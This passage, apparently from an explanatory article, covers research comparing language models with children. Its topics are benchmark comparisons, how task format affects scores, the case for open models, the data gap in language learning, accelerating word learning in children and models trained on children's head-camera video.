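The children did not all see the same items, because the tasks adapted to their ability. The researchers therefore estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each item. In the simplest version of their method, the probability of a correct answer is

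P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

A child whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, before any allowance for guessing.

Larger models were more accurate. They did relatively well on language and mathematics but poorly on matrix reasoning, and every model was close to chance on mental rotation. Tasks that were hard for children also tended to be hard for the more capable models, though this resemblance was weaker than that between two halves of the group of children. The resemblance between models and children was also weaker within a task than across tasks. For example, fractions were hard for children, while counting objects in a picture was hardest for models.

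Tan and colleagues also compared mistakes and found that in mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models' answers were most like those of lower-ability children, who were often younger. In *DevBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark from the same group, models that did better on the language tasks also responded more like people. The newer result suggests that this resemblance depends on which people the models are compared with, since a model that matches adults poorly can match young children better.

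The measure of mistakes is rough, however. It sums d × ln(d ÷ m) over the answer options, where d is the share of children who chose an option and m is the share of runs in which the model chose it. A perfect match scores 0. The researchers replaced any zero share with 10⁻¹², so an option that 10% of children chose and the model never chose adds about 2.5 to the score. But if a model had a 10% chance of choosing that option on each run, there would be about a 35% chance that it never did so in ten runs. Some of the apparent mismatch may therefore come from having too few runs.

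The test items are also public, so some models may have trained on them. LEVANTE's developers checked that the tasks are valid for children, but this doesn't show that the tasks measure the same abilities in models.

### Mitchell's use of Frank's argument

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, took up Frank's argument in a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. In the written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she credited him with the comparison to alien intelligences. She advised researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test rival explanations, vary the test items, look for the mechanism behind an answer, separate competence from performance, and study failures. She cited Hu and Frank's experiments as one example of how a test can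 hide competence.

Mitchell used the debate about whether infants prefer helpers to show how psychologists test rival explanations. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing character in the original show bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When the character bounced in both the helping and the hindering scenes, the infants' preference disappeared. Hamlin replied with new experiments suggesting that changes to the scenes had hidden the climber's goal. Mitchell called the later ManyBabies result strongly negative for the original hypothesis, though Frank had been more cautious.

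### Do tests for people suit models?

In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind objected that psychological tests for people rely on assumptions that may not hold for language models. A six-year-old hasn't read thousands of false-belief stories, so the designers of false-belief tests never had to rule out that a child had learned the answers that way.

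This is a strong objection to giving a model a ready-made test and reporting the score. It is weaker against Frank, who asked for new material, controls and evidence of validity because a familiar test might measure something else. Researchers who study infants can't assume that tests for adults will work either.

But a control rules out only explanations that researchers have thought of. Mitchell and her colleagues gave models puzzles about coloured grids, with numbers standing for the colours, and asked them to state the rule they had used. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. One model's rule relied on the numerical values of the colour codes, which people looking at colours could not have used. Frank's rules make a false conclusion less likely, but researchers also need to examine how a model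 reaches its answers.

### Can an easier format give too much credit?

Another objection is that researchers who use a less demanding format may credit a model with knowledge it can't use. For example, in one of Hu and Frank's problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the easier format, a model succeeded if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models did so by a slight margin, but it would be odd to credit them with reflective reasoning, because they gave much higher probabilities to answers that were neither.

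Hu and Frank replied that the right format depends on what a researcher wants to know. Comparing probabilities can show what a model has learned from text, including knowledge it can't yet express in its answers, but a test of whether people can rely on those answers should require the model to give them. The two formats may not draw on the same knowledge. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) looked for signs that models use their own probabilities when they judge sentences, but found none.

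Hu and Frank also wrote that overclaiming and underclaiming what models can do are both dangerous. The sources consulted contain no statement by Frank on AI risk, alignment or regulation.

### The case for open models

Companies can change or withdraw a closed model without notice, and then nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) lists the divide between closed and open models, hidden training data, and poor reproducibility among the unsolved problems of using language models in cognitive science.

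In *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition* (2023), Frank argued for using open models to study how language and reasoning emerge, much as biologists use laboratory animals to study processes they can't easily examine in people. Researchers can keep a copy of an open model, rerun a test years later and measure probabilities that a closed service may not provide. Hu and Frank left out closed models because they needed those probabilities.

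To check whether a test was in a model's training data, researchers need access to that data as well as to the model. The data was public for only two of the five model families Hu and Frank tested, Pythia and OLMo. To follow an ability as it develops, researchers also need copies of the model saved during training. Tan and colleagues knew of no prominent family of image-and-text models for which such copies had been released, so they could only compare finished models with children of different ages, without following one model as it learned.

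## Why children need far less language than models do

A language model that matches a five-year-old on a test may have needed thousands of times as much language to do so. Frank calls this difference the data gap. It concerns sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data, and doesn't imply that children are more capable. Current models can do many things that no child can, but why they need so much text first is a puzzle.

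### The size of the gap

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Frank estimated how much language children hear by extrapolating from recorded samples. His rough upper bound was 1 million words a month, and his lower bound, for children who hear little speech, was 100,000. At those rates, a child hears between 6 million and 60 million words by age five. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 500 billion tokens, or somewhat under 400 billion words.

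| Learner | Words heard, read or used in training | Compared with a five-year-old who hears a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | One tenth |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | – |
| 20-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million | About 7 times |
| GPT-3 | Nearly 400 billion | About 6,000 times |
| Many current models | 1 to 10 trillion | About 17,000 to 170,000 times |

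The range for current models comes from Feng and Frank's *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). By that range, the gap has widened since Frank's first estimate. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's upper rate of 12 million words a year, that is about 1.1 trillion words, which is consistent with the table.

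The lower bound matters because even children who hear little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school. In 2023, Frank wrote that models trained on human amounts of language could at best produce incoherent text. The BabyLM challenge, a contest that began that year, encourages researchers to do better by limiting training text to 10 million or 100 million words. Because the data are fixed, any difference in results comes from how the models learn.

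### Four possible explanations

Frank suggested three causes, which could all contribute, and also considered whether unequal tests make the gap look larger than it is.

The first cause is evolution. Some psychologists believe that infants are born with core knowledge of objects, agents and events. Others think the structure of the brain makes certain ideas easy to acquire. Either would allow a child to learn more from less language.

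A recent model weakens the case for extensive innate knowledge, at least of the physical world (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026, *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*). The researchers trained a vision model on 868 hours of video from BabyView, a collection of recordings from young children's head-mounted cameras. Frank helped create the collection and co-wrote the paper. The model receives one complete frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and learns to fill in the rest of the later frame. To do this well, it has to infer what is moving and how. Researchers can then find an object's edges by shifting one small patch of it and checking which other parts of the picture the model predicts will move too.

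The model was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It also picked out objects about as well as several systems trained on human-labelled images. Training on just 132 hours from a single child gave similar results on most tasks. The researchers built in a way of learning and procedures for getting answers from the model, but no knowledge of objects. Infants may still have such built-in knowledge, and the model learned nothing about language.

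Frank's second candidate explanation is sensory experience. Children see and touch the things people talk about, whereas a model trained on text has only words. If this were the main reason for the gap, adding vision should help models a great deal.

Adding video has not so far helped models learn language from children's recordings. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of BabyView video and the accompanying speech. Researchers at Meta led the study, and Frank was again a co-author. On tests of matching language to pictures, where guessing gives 50%, the models scored 53.6% and 50.5%. The same designs scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a comparable number of captioned images. Captions describe what is in a picture, but people at home often talk about something else. When the researchers shuffled all the captions so they no longer matched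 the images, these scores also fell to chance. Learning from video and speech together did not improve the models' language skills either.

These results show that current methods make poor use of a child's sensory experience, though that experience may still be useful to a child. Lin and colleagues set up a public challenge on this problem in which entrants may train only on BabyView. They suggested that better models might follow people's gaze and pointing, or connect speech to events shortly before or after it.

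The third possible explanation is social interaction. Adults often simplify their speech for children, and children can respond. Frank saw some support for this in how chatbots became better at conversation after training on human feedback. But that training comes after a model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so it doesn't show that interaction reduces the amount of language needed.

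An earlier study from Frank's group suggested that simplified speech might be worse training data than BabyLM's mixture of texts, although it should be unusually good if it explains why children need far less language than models. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) then trained small models on BabyView transcripts from 20 families. With all 2.8 million tokens, the best model identified the grammatical sentence in 67% of pairs, where chance is 50%, but did no better than chance on everyday knowledge about the world. Some families' speech produced better models than others', and the amount of speech, the mix of words and features of the conversation all helped to predict which.

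Feng and Frank then trained separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. The models predicted speech from the home they were trained on much better than speech from other homes, mainly because of words that had never appeared in their training data. Their grammar scores differed little from one child to another, so it seems unlikely that some especially instructive kind of home speech explains the gap between children and models. However, a model trained on transcripts can't ask a question or get an answer, so these experiments provide little evidence about the value of taking part in conversation.

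Finally, researchers may be comparing children and models unfairly. They often give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. Hu and Frank's work on task demands showed how much a test's format can affect performance. Fairer tests could change estimates of how much language a model needs to acquire a given ability. But Frank pointed out that human adults pass most of the tests researchers give language models, and even adults who read a lot have encountered only about a thousandth as many words as GPT-3.

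### Children's word learning accelerates

A child's efficiency may also change with age. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) compared each word to a bucket that gains a drop every time the child hears it. The child starts to say the word when the bucket is full. Frank asked whether the drops get bigger as the child grows.

Frank calculated the probability P that a child says a word from the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ, with the same formula that *LEVANTE-bench* uses for test questions. He added a rule for how ability grows with the child's age t, in months:

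θ(t) = ξ + κ × ln(t ÷ 18) + ln(365).

Here ξ is the child's basic learning efficiency, 18 months is a reference age, and 365 is roughly the number of hours a young child is awake in a month. The key parameter, κ (kappa), sets how quickly ability rises with age. If κ is 1, every hour of language adds the same amount; if κ is greater than 1, later hours add more.

The odds of saying a word, P ÷ (1 − P), equal e^(θ − δ), so they grow in proportion to t^κ. Doubling a child's age therefore multiplies the odds by 2^κ. Suppose a 12-month-old has a 0.1% chance of saying a particular word. If κ is 1, the odds double by 24 months and the chance becomes 0.2%. If κ is 11, the odds rise 2,048-fold and the chance becomes 67%.

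Frank estimated κ from CDI vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, using data from Wordbank. Three of the five datasets covered American English, one Norwegian and one Japanese. He used only children with at least three checklists, because one isn't enough to tell whether a child learned efficiently from the start or is learning faster over time. The average κ was between 10.6 and 13.3 in every dataset, and he estimated that 99.5% of children had a κ above 1.

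A version of the model with κ fixed at 1 fitted far worse. It predicted that children would not learn some of the English words on the checklist until 254 months (over 21 years). The accelerating version predicted that they would learn all of them between 14 and 35 months. An increase in the amount of speech is unlikely to explain this acceleration, since recordings from four other studies showed little change with age in how many words children heard per hour.

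To compare children with language models, Frank trained small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design from OpenAI, on transcripts of conversations with children. He trained ten models on each of 18 amounts of text, from 500,000 words to 24 million, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For each word, he measured the model's surprisal, which is high when the model gave that word a low probability. He calculated how steeply surprisal fell as the amount of text grew and converted the result to the same scale as κ. The values clustered around 1.

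Frank had used different methods for children and models, so he also applied the models' method to the children's data. The typical κ was still about 8 in one English dataset and about 10 in another. He also estimated how much the models gained overall from more text. Each doubling removed about a fifth of the error that more text could still remove, regardless of how much text the model had already learned from. For children, the equivalent share rose as they learned.

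Several things could make children's language learning speed up as they get older. Frank, Zettersten and a dozen colleagues found that the speed, accuracy and consistency of word recognition all improve with age, so an older child may get more out of each sentence. Memory also improves, and children use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words. Standard language models don't mature in this way, and it is unclear whether their training gives them anything like a child's growing ability to make inferences.

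Frank did not test these causes. His evidence is that one set of equations fits better than others, and he did not experimentally change how children learn. Acceleration is therefore a possible reason for the data gap, but acceleration itself still needs explaining.

Another limitation is that he relies on checklists in which parents report the words their children say. Children may understand a word well before they can pronounce it, so some of the acceleration could come from improvements in speaking. Surprisal measures how well a model predicts a word in context, which is different from both saying and understanding it.

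The models were also small and used an old design. Much larger models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but usually only after training on far more words than a child hears. The study is good evidence that ordinary training on a child-sized amount of text doesn't produce acceleration, but other designs or training methods might. Frank disclosed that a gift from Meta, which develops language models, helped pay for the computing. Meta also helped fund the BabyView recordings.

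### Learning words from children's own video

The GPT-2 models had only text to learn from. Researchers can use recordings from head-mounted cameras to test whether a model can learn words from what a child sees and hears. An earlier collection, SAYCam, contains about 400 hours from three children. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on about 60 hours from one of them, and it learned to match words to pictures, including pictures of objects it had not seen before. The method also worked when Vong repeated it with the other two children, but accuracy varied.

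Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used 2,441 hours of BabyView recordings from 48 children, equal to about seven months of one child's waking life. To separate learning to see from learning what words refer to, they left already-trained vision models unchanged and trained only the connection between words and images. This training made each utterance more similar to its matching video frame and less similar to other frames.

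In the test, the model chose which of four photographs matched a word, for 60 common objects. It was right 81.6% of the time, against 25% by chance, when its vision came from a model trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. Accuracy was far lower with vision trained only on the children's video, though still above chance when there was enough data. Both kinds of vision model could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the hard part seems to be finding the right object in a cluttered home.

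Only a small part of the speech was useful for this purpose. Google's Gemini model classified about 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible in the frame, and a comparison with human ratings suggested that the true figure was nearer 16%. Training on the utterances Gemini selected raised accuracy to 88.8%, and removing them from the full set reduced it sharply. These results fit Frank's 2009 model of word learning, in which the learner has to infer which objects, if any, a speaker is talking about. But children have no second system to select the helpful utterances, so a realistic learner would have to find them itself.

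The near-chance results in *EgoBabyVLM* are less surprising when compared with these scores. Lin and colleagues had about a third as much video, trained the models' vision on that video alone, and tested grammar as well as single words. Aw and colleagues' vision model suggests that children's recordings contain enough information for much better vision, but they left combining their model with language to future work.

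Even with vision added, the models still learned on a different schedule from children. Frank and colleagues converted the amount of training data into years of experience and compared the models' word learning with the growth of children's vocabulary. The models began to match words to pictures after relatively little data and improved gradually, whereas children started later and then improved much faster. The conversion is approximate, and the models saw the recordings many times in random order. The families were mostly well off and usually recorded at home, so the video probably leaves out much of the variety in children's lives.

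### Children as active learners

Models trained on recordings can't try out an idea or choose what to look at. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers this central to the difference between children and AI. She argues that children build theories of how the world works and revise them by experimenting. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) described one of her team's comparisons between AI models and four-year-olds, which used on-screen machines that lit up for some combinations of blocks but not others. To solve such a problem, the child or model has to discover how an unfamiliar machine works, with no existing answer to imitate.

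*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), from the same line of research, reports that children and adults are sensitive to how controllable and how variable outcomes are when they choose what to try. If children seek out informative evidence in this way, they could learn more from each experience than a model that receives text in the order its developers supply it. However, these studies are about cause and effect, and it is not clear how much experimenting speeds up word learning.

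Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics applies a similar idea to language. According to the institute, in the framework she and her colleagues published in 2025, how children learn matters more than how much they hear. A baby who can crawl reaches new toys, and one who can point can draw an adult's attention to them. Each new skill gives children more ways to learn, which could help explain why their learning accelerates as they grow. They also receive information from several senses at once. But the framework brings together existing evidence and does not measure how many fewer words children need to hear because of their own activity.

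The head-camera studies can't settle this. Aw and colleagues showed that a model can learn a good deal about the physical world just by watching the recordings, but a child had already decided where to point the camera. They suggest that a future model could learn to choose its own actions, which researchers could compare with the children's own head and hand movements.
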